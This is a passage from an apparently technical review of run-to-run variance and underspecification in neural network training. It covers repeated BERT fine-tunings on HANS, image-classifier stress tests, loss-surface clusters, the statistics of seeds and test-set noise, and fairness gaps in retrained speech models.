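For any one network, the researchers could also construct a small fixed shift to add to every test input. In their plotted examples, the shift tripled that network's error and left the average error of independently drawn networks almost unchanged. The shift is much smaller than the inputs, but the researchers chose it using full knowledge of the target network. The result proves that each network has its own weak direction, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary changes in data often lie in that direction.

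### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

By 2018, researchers had seen networks with equal test scores behave differently on new inputs in artificial tasks. That year, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but on the new kind of sequence where they varied most, their accuracy ranged from near 0% to over 90%. A critic could have objected that the designers of such tasks had deliberately left out the examples that would have shown the networks which rule to learn.

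McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary text. They fine-tuned the BERT language model 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

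On ordinary MNLI examples outside the training set, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on only 71–73%. Of 9,815 examples, all 100 models were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526.

The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that always took the shortcut would score 0% on pairs of this kind, and random guessing would score 50%. The results for the five kinds of sentence that test this shortcut were:

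| Sentences on which the word-overlap shortcut fails | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| With a conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Some of the 100 models took the shortcut on every swapped sentence, while at least one mostly avoided it. A user could not have told from the ordinary test scores which kind of model they had.

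All 100 models failed on the passive sentences, so retraining with a new seed would almost certainly not fix that problem. The same training recipe can produce both failures that every run shares and failures that depend on the run, even within a single test set. Even the best run did only modestly better than guessing on the swapped sentences.

All the models started from the same pretrained weights, so most of each network was identical at the start. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining as well would make the models vary even more.

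### Image classifiers and gender associations

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in several fields. They retrained models with different seeds, checked that the ordinary test scores were close, and then ran *stress tests*, which evaluate models on inputs chosen to reveal behaviour the ordinary test set does not cover.

In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They tested the copies on digitally degraded ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

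| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The spread on pixelated images is more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. This is the most striking figure in the table, but it isn't typical, since changes in brightness raised the spread only slightly. A model's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the degraded ones, so a developer could not rely on the best test score to find the most robust run.

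On ObjectNet the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, but two runs gave different labels for 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% on ImageNet. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's categories. On ImageNet photographs from those categories, the runs disagreed on 24.5%.

Part of the remaining increase is unsurprising, because models make more errors on harder images, and two models that are both wrong can choose different labels. D'Amour and colleagues therefore tested whether the runs differed in accuracy by more than chance would explain. On ImageNet the differences were consistent with chance (p = 0.203), but on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings, some runs were slightly but significantly more accurate than others (p = 0.002).

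The problem persisted in a larger image classifier with more pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned this model 30 times from one checkpoint pretrained on 300 million images. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose to 86.2%, and two runs disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images, half the figure for ResNet-50. But on images with altered contrast, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 1.9 points, larger than ResNet-50's.

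In the language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test compared "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" with sentences about people in various professions, such as "a doctor is walking". For each model, the researchers calculated how strongly its ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models did about equally well on the ordinary task. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, among entirely different types of model.

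Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other. The study's F-statistics, which compare variation between pretraining runs with variation within them, imply that the pretraining seed accounts for about 30% of the variance in gender correlation on the similarity task and 26% on the pronoun task. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pretraining runs, but they support McCoy and colleagues' conjecture that repeating pretraining adds variation.

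The team also repeated the HANS experiment with these checkpoints and added a dozen other language stress tests. A model's score on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another, except when both tested for the same weakness, so a run that had avoided one shortcut could still have learned another.

The medical results are more mixed. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier varied more on some skin types than on the test set as a whole. For three of the four skin types examined, the small number of photographs could explain the variation. For the fourth, the evidence was modest (p = 0.03), and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

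These experiments used models that are small and old by current standards. The 2026 speech study by Ginjala and colleagues found the same pattern in a more recent system.

### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training could end at many low points of the loss, all equally good on the training data, and that the seed determined which one a run reached. Later researchers tested this idea on the same 100 BERT models.

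A model's weights can serve as the coordinates of a point, with the loss as the height of a surface above it. To explore the surface between models A and B, one can mix their weights:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

As α moves from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. In the two-weight model, the loss stays at zero along the whole line. For example, the midpoint between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is (0.5, 0.5), which also fits the training data perfectly.

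In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured MNLI loss along straight lines in weight space between the BERT models. The loss stayed low between some pairs, but between others it rose to a barrier, so mixing the weights of two good models produced a bad one. The models fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and higher ones between them. The researchers identified the clusters from MNLI loss alone before comparing the clusters' accuracy on the HANS sentences that defeat the word-overlap shortcut.

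| Cluster | Models | Average accuracy on MNLI | Average accuracy on the HANS word-overlap sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The models in the smaller cluster behaved as if word order hardly mattered. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, but they tended to rely on a different faulty shortcut, treating any complete clause inside a sentence as implied by that sentence.

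Differences between clusters account for only about 29% of the variance in accuracy on the word-overlap sentences, calculated by applying the law of total variance to the clusters' sizes, averages and standard deviations. The remaining 71% is within clusters. In the larger cluster, accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points. Two models in the same region of the loss surface can therefore still differ considerably on new sentences.

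In a similar experiment with BERT models that detect duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues followed the clusters during training. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly settled in it. Training for longer would therefore not have brought all the runs into one cluster.

The researchers also found curved paths between models from different clusters along which the loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant, so the clusters are not completely separate valleys. The models along those paths did badly on HANS, which means many poor solutions lie close to the good ones at nearly the same loss. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, showed no clear clusters and did better on the word-overlap sentences.

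Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network these models differ. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERT models on the word-overlap sentences and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. Joining models from different groups also had little effect if the join came early, but accuracy dropped sharply if it came after about three quarters of the layers. So the good and bad models process text similarly at first and diverge near the end.

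Both studies suggest that data like the training data can contain some sign of how a model will behave elsewhere. The ordinary test score gave little indication, but comparing the models' weights and internal layers on the same MNLI data revealed a difference. However, these comparisons need several models, and they show only that two models differ, not which one will answer correctly on new inputs.

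### Sharp outputs and the set of solutions

The training loss is an average over training examples, so it constrains a model's outputs only where there are data. On other inputs, they depend on the rest of the recipe, including the architecture, the starting weights and the path gradient descent takes. These factors can be enough to make runs agree. The 100 BERT models were reasonably consistent on five of the six broad categories in HANS, and the ResNet-50 runs differed little on brightened images. A developer who knows a recipe is underspecified still has to measure how much its runs differ on the inputs that matter.

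The sharpness of one model's outputs can't replace that measurement. To see why, turn the two-weight model into one that answers yes or no:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(w₁a + w₂b − 0.5)))

The number k controls how sharp the probabilities are. On the input (1, 0), with k = 2, the model with weights (0.9, 0.1) gives "yes" a probability of 69%, and the model with weights (0.1, 0.9) gives it 31%. Each model has an output entropy of 0.89 bits. With k = 10, the probabilities are 98% and 2%, and each model's output entropy falls to 0.13 bits.

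If the recipe is equally likely to return either model, the pooled answers have 1 bit of entropy at both k = 2 and k = 10. The part that comes from not knowing which run produced the model rises from 0.11 bits at k = 2 to 0.87 bits at k = 10. Each model is far more predictable at k = 10, but the weights are the same and the two solutions still have equal loss. Across-run variance depends on how the solutions that the recipe can return differ from one another, which the output entropy of a single solution does not measure.

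## How to set up a repeated-training experiment

Measuring across-run variance requires paying for several training runs, so it helps to decide in advance which parts of training to repeat, which behaviour to test and how many runs are needed to support the conclusion.

### Choosing what to vary

Training usually has several random elements, including the starting weights, the order of the data and, in many recipes, random changes to the training examples (*data augmentation*), such as flipping photographs. A developer can give each element its own seed, then change one seed and hold the others fixed.

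Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, did this with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained 100 models for each row of this table:

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
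| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the processor's arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

With all four elements varying, the standard deviation was 0.26 points, hardly more than when any one of them varied alone. If the elements contributed separately, their variances would add up, and the standard deviation would be about 0.47 points. So fixing the starting weights doesn't remove a quarter of the variance, or any other fixed share of it.

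This result depends on the length of training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment with thousands of runs of a similar classifier. With 64 passes over the data (*epochs*), varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and varying everything gave 0.160. With four epochs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45. Varying everything is the safe default because it gives the full spread at any training length.

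Developers of language models also have to choose which stages to repeat. Repeating only post-training leaves out the variation from pretraining. If they pretrain 100 times and post-train each checkpoint once, the results include variation from both stages, but developers can't tell how much came from each.

A *nested* design can separate them. It repeats pretraining a few times and post-trains each resulting checkpoint several times. The law of total variance then splits the variance of a score S according to the pretraining run P:

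Var(S) = Var(E[S | P]) + E[Var(S | P)]

The first term on the right is the variance between pretraining runs. The second is the variance between post-training runs that share a checkpoint.

The BERT experiments by D'Amour and colleagues used five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned 20 times. The averages of the five groups would differ slightly even if the pretraining seed had no effect, because each average comes from only 20 models. The F-statistic accounts for this by dividing 20 times the variance of the group averages by the variance within groups. It is close to 1 when the pretraining seed has no effect. Pretraining's share of the variance is about (F − 1)/(F + 19).

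On HANS, F was 4.95, which means differences between pretrained checkpoints accounted for 16% of the variance. On a test with spelling errors, F was 25.1 and the share was 55%. An experiment with a single pretrained checkpoint would have missed more than half of the variance on the spelling test.

The estimate of the first term depends mainly on the number of pretraining runs, so fine-tuning each checkpoint more times would barely improve it. Developers who can afford only one pretraining run can still make a sound claim about post-training from that checkpoint, but not about the whole recipe.

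### Whether the same seed repeats a run

Fixing every seed does not guarantee that a run will repeat exactly, because the order of additions on a graphics processor can vary, causing rounding differences like those described above for servers. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation. Developers can prevent this only by choosing deterministic routines, which reduced speed by about 15% in this case.

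In the table above, rounding alone produced nearly as much spread as all the random elements together, because training amplifies tiny differences. To demonstrate this, Summers and Dinneen trained a model with deterministic arithmetic, then repeated the run with one starting weight changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three.

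By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points. But when the researchers repeated the experiment many times, altering a different weight each time, the finished models varied roughly as much as models trained with different seeds. Jordan confirmed this by multiplying one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered models disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for models trained with different seeds.

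The two-weight model doesn't amplify differences in this way. Training leaves w₁ − w₂ at its starting value, so a change of 10⁻¹⁰ at the start is no larger at the end. Summers and Dinneen likewise found that single-layer networks stayed close together after a tiny change, while deeper ones did not.

It is less clear how long training stays this sensitive. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier deterministically up to a chosen point, copied it, changed the copy slightly and trained both versions on the same data in the same order. They then measured the loss barrier between the two finished networks. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only changes as large as 10% of the scale of the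 starting weights produced any barrier.

Summers and Dinneen found a much slower decline. They kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting them differ, and the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start.

Both results can be right. Kwok and colleagues made one small change, whereas the runs in the earlier study had different random elements at every later step. The studies also used different measures, and networks with no barrier between them can still disagree about individual images.

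Starting from a pretrained model generally makes training more stable, though more pretraining doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the final checkpoint was the least stable, with the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a larger language model, less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. A developer who measures the spread on an early checkpoint to save money may therefore underestimate it for the final one.

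A developer can check whether a seed fully determines a training run by training twice with the same seed and comparing the weights. If the weights differ, the two runs count as separate samples from the recipe, much like runs with different seeds. If they match, the second run adds nothing to an estimate of variance across runs. Exact repetition is useful for finding bugs, but the recipe can still produce different results with other seeds.

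Giving two training recipes the same seed also doesn't make a comparison between them fairer. The change in the recipe alters the weights, training amplifies the difference, and after a long run the noise in the two scores no longer cancels.

### Checking differences on stress tests

Before comparing behaviour on new inputs, the developer should check that the runs score about equally on ordinary held-out data. A run with a much lower score may have trained badly, so its failure on a stress test is weak evidence of underspecification. The run still belongs in the results, because anyone who uses the recipe could get one like it. If the developer leaves it out, the results apply to a different recipe, one that includes discarding bad runs.

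D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A *stratified* test splits the ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the scores. A *shifted* test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as photographs from a new camera. A *contrastive* test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Contrastive tests can reveal a particular fault that an average score over shifted data would hide.

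The researchers then examine the spread of stress-test scores in three ways, starting with its size. They can compare it with the spread on the ordinary test or, if the two scores use different scales, with a difference measured outside the experiment. On StereoSet, a test of stereotypes in language models, the scores of the five pretrained BERT models spanned 3.35 points. This was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

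The researchers also check whether a run's ordinary score predicts its stress-test score. If it does, the runs weren't equivalent, and the developer can choose a good one by its ordinary score. They use the Spearman correlation, which compares how the runs rank on the two tests. Estimating it well takes many runs. For the 50 ResNet-50 runs, the correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.47, so even with 50 runs, the researchers could not rule out a moderate relationship.

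The remaining step is to check whether the differences are systematic, because some runs will score higher than others by luck, especially on a small test. A permutation test estimates how much the scores would vary if no model were really better than another. For each test item, it shuffles the results at random among the models. It then recalculates each model's accuracy and the variance of the accuracies, and repeats the whole process many times. If the real variance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the differences are probably systematic.

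A small group of test items needs a different shuffle, one that randomly reassigns the group labels. For the skin-condition classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the photographs to see how much accuracy would vary between runs on a random group of the same size.

Looking at the outputs themselves also helps. The researchers compared two eye-disease models by their *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The models' calibration was almost identical on the four camera types used in training but clearly different on the new one.

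### Comparing runs item by item

The earlier example of two models that each score 60% but agree on only 20% of items comes from a diagram in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025). It doesn't match any of the paper's measured results, but it is possible for yes/no questions. Suppose the first model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and the second gets the other 40 right plus 20 of the first model's 60. The models then agree only on the 20 questions that both got right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 52% (0.6² + 0.4²).

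The agreement that Bui and colleagues measured was much higher. They fine-tuned two language models with ten seeds on a range of standard tasks and compared all 45 pairs of runs for each task. These are three of the results for RoBERTa-large:

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs (points) | Two runs agree | Both runs are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 92.0% | 0.06 | 95.6% | 89.8% |
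| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 68.6% | 2.77 | 80.4% | 58.8% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 73.0% | 16.83 | 64.9% | 55.4% |

The paper calls the spread "variance", but its formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations.

On QQP, the seed matters more than the spread of 0.06 points suggests. Two runs gave different answers to 4.4% of the questions, but the disagreements almost cancelled out in the average.

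For the second model, Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Llama's scores varied less than RoBERTa's on most tasks, but the researchers found no such trend in agreement on individual items. Because the models differ in many other ways, the comparison can't isolate LoRA's effect.

The error rate gives a rough estimate of how often two runs will disagree. Jordan, following earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, proves that two runs disagree on average exactly as often as one run is wrong, provided the votes of many runs are calibrated. For example, if 30% of runs call each image in a group a cat, then 30% of those images should be cats. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers fit this rule well. They were wrong on 10.0% of images and disagreed on 10.7%. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can agree more than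 the rule implies. The RoBERTa runs on QQP were wrong on 8.0% of questions but disagreed on only 4.4%.

### Removing sampling noise

When models sample their outputs, the measured average for each run is only an estimate. Errors in these estimates make the runs look more different than they are.

Suppose four runs each answer the same yes/no question 20 times and give 2, 2, 4 and 16 yes-answers. Their yes-rates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.3. The observed variance across runs is

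(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.5²) / 3 = 0.1133

We divide by 3 instead of 4 because the mean comes from the same four runs.

The variance of one run's answers is p(1 − p), which averages 0.125 over the four runs. Multiplying by 20/19 allows for the fact that each p is itself an estimate from 20 answers, and gives a within-model variance of 0.132. The average of 20 answers has one twentieth of that variance, or 0.0066. Subtracting this sampling noise gives the corrected across-run variance:

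0.1133 − 0.0066 = 0.107

The correction is small here, but it can change the conclusion when the runs give similar results. If the runs gave 5, 6, 7 and 6 yes-answers, the observed variance would be 0.0017 and the expected sampling noise 0.011. The corrected variance would be negative, which is impossible, so the best estimate would be zero.

Taking more samples from each run would barely improve the original estimate, because it depends almost entirely on the run with 16 yes-answers. Without that run, the observed variance would be 0.003, less than the sampling noise. It would take more runs to tell whether training produces such a model one time in four or one time in forty.

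### Removing test-set noise

Test scores also vary because a test contains a limited number of items. Suppose a test has 10,000 images. Every run gives the same result on 9,000 of them and has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the other 1,000. The number of right answers among those 1,000 has a variance of 250, so the score has a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. The runs' scores differ only by chance in this example, so choosing the run with the highest score would not improve accuracy on new images.

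Jordan found that a standard CIFAR-10 recipe behaves much like this. He trained 60,000 models for 64 epochs each. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, close to the 0.145 that independent errors would give. When he split the test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

To estimate the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy over the whole distribution from which the test items come, Jordan subtracts the part that independent errors would produce:

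σ² = n/(n − 1) × [ Var(score) − (1/n²) Σ vᵢ ]

Here n is the number of test items, and vᵢ is the variance across runs of the result on item i, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For the 64-epoch models, the estimated true standard deviation was only 0.033 points. If each run samples one answer per item, vᵢ already includes the sampling noise, so this correction removes both kinds of noise.

The same method can distinguish between two models that both look unstable. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task with 1,725 test items. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because variances add.

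| Model | Observed standard deviation (points) | Estimated true standard deviation | Noise from the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.83 |

The test set adds about the same noise in both cases, but the true spread is ten times as large for BERT-large. So rerunning the training and keeping the model with the best validation score is worthwhile for BERT-large but nearly useless for BERT-base. BERT-base runs in the top 15% on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

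A large change in the true spread can also produce only a small change in the observed spread. When Jordan doubled the learning rate (the size of the training steps) from 0.5 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy increased fivefold.

For yes/no tasks, Jordan gives a formula for estimating the variance of the test score between runs without retraining. If the votes of many runs are calibrated and the true spread between runs is small, the variance is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test items. A model with a 10% error rate on 1,000 items would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points from test-set noise alone. The formula was accurate on 511 yes/no tasks made from CIFAR-10, but the votes may not be calibrated on new kinds of input.

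Jordan concludes that in standard training all seeds produce models with nearly equal true accuracy, which would make much of the variation in test scores harmless. The evidence is strong for average accuracy on inputs like the training data, but it doesn't extend to individual inputs. Only 36% of the 60,000 models classified one CIFAR-10 image correctly, so the result for that image depends heavily on the seed.

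The argument also weakens under distribution shift, as Jordan points out. He trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and estimated the true spread on five sets of images:

| Test images | Estimated true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
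| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

On sketches, about 50 runs are enough to find two models whose true accuracy differs by more than one percentage point. That difference is still far smaller than the range among the BERT models on swapped sentences, which ran from 0% to 66%.

A claim about accuracy on future inputs requires the corrected spread, but predicting the next model's score on the same benchmark requires the observed spread.

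### How many runs to train

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is uncertain. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the typical error in an estimate from n runs is about 1/√(2(n − 1)) of its value.

| Runs | Typical error in the estimated standard deviation | 95% interval for the true value, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 6 | 32% | 0.62 to 2.5 |
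| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.2 |

These figures don't apply to rare failures. Six runs will more often than not miss a failure that affects one run in ten.

Comparing two recipes by training each once is harder still. If each recipe's scores have a standard deviation of σ across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ.

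*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. After spending weeks comparing data sets and recipes, the researchers trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

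The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, so two single runs would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to stand out from retraining variation. If the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 points is a 95% margin, the equivalent margin for retraining is 1.96 × 4.4, or ±8.6 points. That is 2.5 times the sampling error, a little more than the paper's estimate of roughly twice. But three runs give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

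To plan a comparison, a developer can calculate the number of runs each recipe needs:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the difference to detect, and the constants give a 90% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. With σ = 4.4, the researchers would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. Neither was feasible. One effect on accuracy, of 6.9 points, was still statistically significant (p = 0.0008) because they could estimate it from 15 independently trained models instead of a single pair.

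However, two of the three scores are almost equal and the third is much lower, which suggests an occasional failure rather than a bell-shaped spread. In the low run, 41% of answers lacked the final line the prompt requested, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Its logic score was 35.6, while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. If the recipe sometimes fails this way, the share of failed runs is more informative than a standard deviation.

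Other behaviour hardly changed between the same three runs. The reasoning was entirely in Greek in all three, with typical lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words. The noise therefore has to be measured separately for each outcome. It may also differ between models. All three runs used one configuration of one model family, so the researchers present the 4.4 points as a reason to distrust single-run comparisons and don't claim that the figure holds elsewhere.

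## Results for current speech and language models

Since the BERT and ImageNet experiments described above, researchers have repeated some or all of the training of newer speech and language models. They found large differences between runs in some experiments and close agreement in others, depending on which behaviour they measured and which stage of training they repeated.

### One speech model adapted six times

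The speech study by Ginjala and colleagues separates the two kinds of variability unusually well. Its models use greedy decoding, so any sizeable difference between their transcripts of the same recording must come from training.

The researchers adapted Granite-Speech-2B, which has three parts. An encoder turns sound into numerical features, a projector compresses them into a short sequence of audio tokens, and a two-billion-parameter language model generates the transcript. The researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained the projector and a small set of weights added to the language model in one pass over 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English recordings.

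All six runs started from the released model's weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Starting from shared weights should make runs more alike than training from scratch would.

Yet the spread in word error rate across these runs was 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings and 8.57 on Common Voice. The run with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer who chose among the six by ordinary validation would have chosen the worst one for the new recordings.

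Some of the extra spread arises because Common Voice is harder, so the researchers divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate on each test. The result was 1.1% on ordinary held-out LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on LibriSpeech's harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Most of the increase appears only when the recordings come from a different source.

A version with a language model four times as large showed the same pattern, with a spread of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Those figures come from three seeds, which typically span about two thirds of the range that six would. Six runs would therefore spread about 4 points on Common Voice, so the larger model may be more stable, although three runs are too few to be sure.

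### Fairness gaps between groups of speakers

The study's main purpose was to find out how much retraining changes a system's fairness. The researchers measured a *normalized gap*, which is the difference between the highest and lowest word error rates among groups of speakers, divided by the overall rate. If the highest and lowest rates are 12% and 6% and the overall rate is 8%, the gap is 0.75.

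One study compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how much the projector compresses the audio. The projector turned ten seconds of speech into 63 to 168 audio tokens, depending on the setting. Nine of the runs paired each of three compression settings with each of three seeds. In these runs, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups on Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings with demographic labels. Compression accounted for 8.3%.

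The 85.3% covers only the part of the seed's effect that is the same at all three compression settings. A seed that widened the gap at one setting and narrowed it at another would contribute to the remaining 6.4%. So a given seed, which fixes the order of the recordings, had much the same effect on the gap at every setting. Matching the seeds of two recipes can therefore make a comparison fairer in a short adaptation from shared weights, though it doesn't after long training.

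The study reports a p-value of 0.009 for this result, from a test that shuffles the seed labels within each compression setting. That looks too low. With three seeds and three settings, there are only 36 distinct ways to match up the runs, so the smallest p-value such a test can give is about 0.028.

The seed produced a larger standard deviation than compression in 23 of 30 combinations of a grouping and a fairness measure. But compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gap between genders and 90.8% of the variation between age groups.

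The usual error bars would not have shown how much the runs differed. Black speakers had the highest error rates at every compression setting. For this group, the six runs spanned 4.68 points, while the 95% interval from resampling the recordings for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

Ginjala and colleagues also checked whether test-set noise or differences in overall accuracy could explain the spread across seeds. When they enlarged an accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the resampling interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. Test-set noise was therefore not the cause.

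The accent measure, which is the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's, correlated at 0.94 with a run's overall error rate. Adjusting for overall accuracy left only 4% of the measure's variance across seeds. The normalized gap between ethnic groups kept 81% of its variance after the same adjustment, so it is much better evidence that retraining changes how a model treats different groups.

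They retrained four of the models without dropout to find out how the seed produces these differences. The standard deviation of the ethnicity gap was still 78% of its original value. The main cause is therefore probably the order of the recordings, although they did not rule out a contribution from hardware rounding.

Adding more varied data made the seed matter less. The researchers repeated the experiment with 960 hours of speech, including 500 hours of LibriSpeech's harder recordings. The seed then produced a larger standard deviation than compression in only 6 of the 30 combinations. For the ethnicity gap, the two standard deviations were about equal.

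More data of the same kind did not make training more repeatable. When the amount of clean speech rose from 100 to 460 hours, the standard deviation across seeds grew by a factor of 1.37. Training for three passes over the 460 hours instead of one also increased the spread. Similarly, adding examples with equal features to the two-weight model does not determine its weights, because that requires an example with unequal features. A separate comparison that changed the variety of the speech but not the number of recordings was consistent with this, but with only six runs the result was not statistically significant.

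### Fifty pretraining runs that mostly agree

The six speech models shared one pretrained starting point. Repeating pretraining itself takes much more computation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides one public set of such runs for text-generating models, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed the starting weights and the composition of the text batches. Each run lasted 143,000 steps on a collection of about 300 billion tokens.

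The runs were largely consistent. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and they learned to represent parts of speech, sentence structure and other linguistic information at similar points in training.

Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both of them training models with 410 million parameters. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. A developer would notice this failure during training, unlike the failures on Common Voice, which did not show up in the ordinary scores.

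The researchers also tried to detect the two outlier runs from statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and spread. These runs began to look abnormal long before their test scores fell. But predicting the final scores reliably required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so stopping a bad run then would save at most 16% of its training compute.

Agreement on average accuracy did not mean agreement on each question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the latter with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

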